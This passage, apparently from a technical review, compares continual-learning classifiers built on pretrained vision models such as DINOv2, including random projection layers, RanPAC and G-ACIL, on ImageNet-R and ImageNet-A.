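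Li and colleagues ran their comparisons on three pretrained models, two of them transformers. With the older transformer and five new classes per task, their method beat the joint linear probe by 5.4 points on ImageNet-R and 4.8 on ImageNet-A. With DINOv2, a stronger model, the leads shrank to 2.1 and 1.9 points. RanPAC did much worse than plain class averages on ImageNet-A with DINOv2, at 48.6% against 68.9%. Its adaptation step is a more likely cause than its random layer, because G-ACIL, which has a random layer but doesn't adapt the network first, got 67.6%, though that is still no better than class averages.

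Earlier evidence suggests the opposite, that better features gain more from the random layer. In McDonnell and colleagues' tests without adaptation, the layer added 1.7 points on ImageNet-R with ResNet50, 4.2 with the vision transformer and 9.1 with CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions. A cleaner test would fit the same ridge readout to DINOv2's features with and without the random layer, but Li and colleagues did not include plain ridge regression in their comparison.

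Using a better pretrained model can improve accuracy more than adding a random layer. According to *DINOv3* (2025), a plain linear readout trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs scored 91.1% on ImageNet-R with the largest DINOv3 model and 81.1% with DINOv2.
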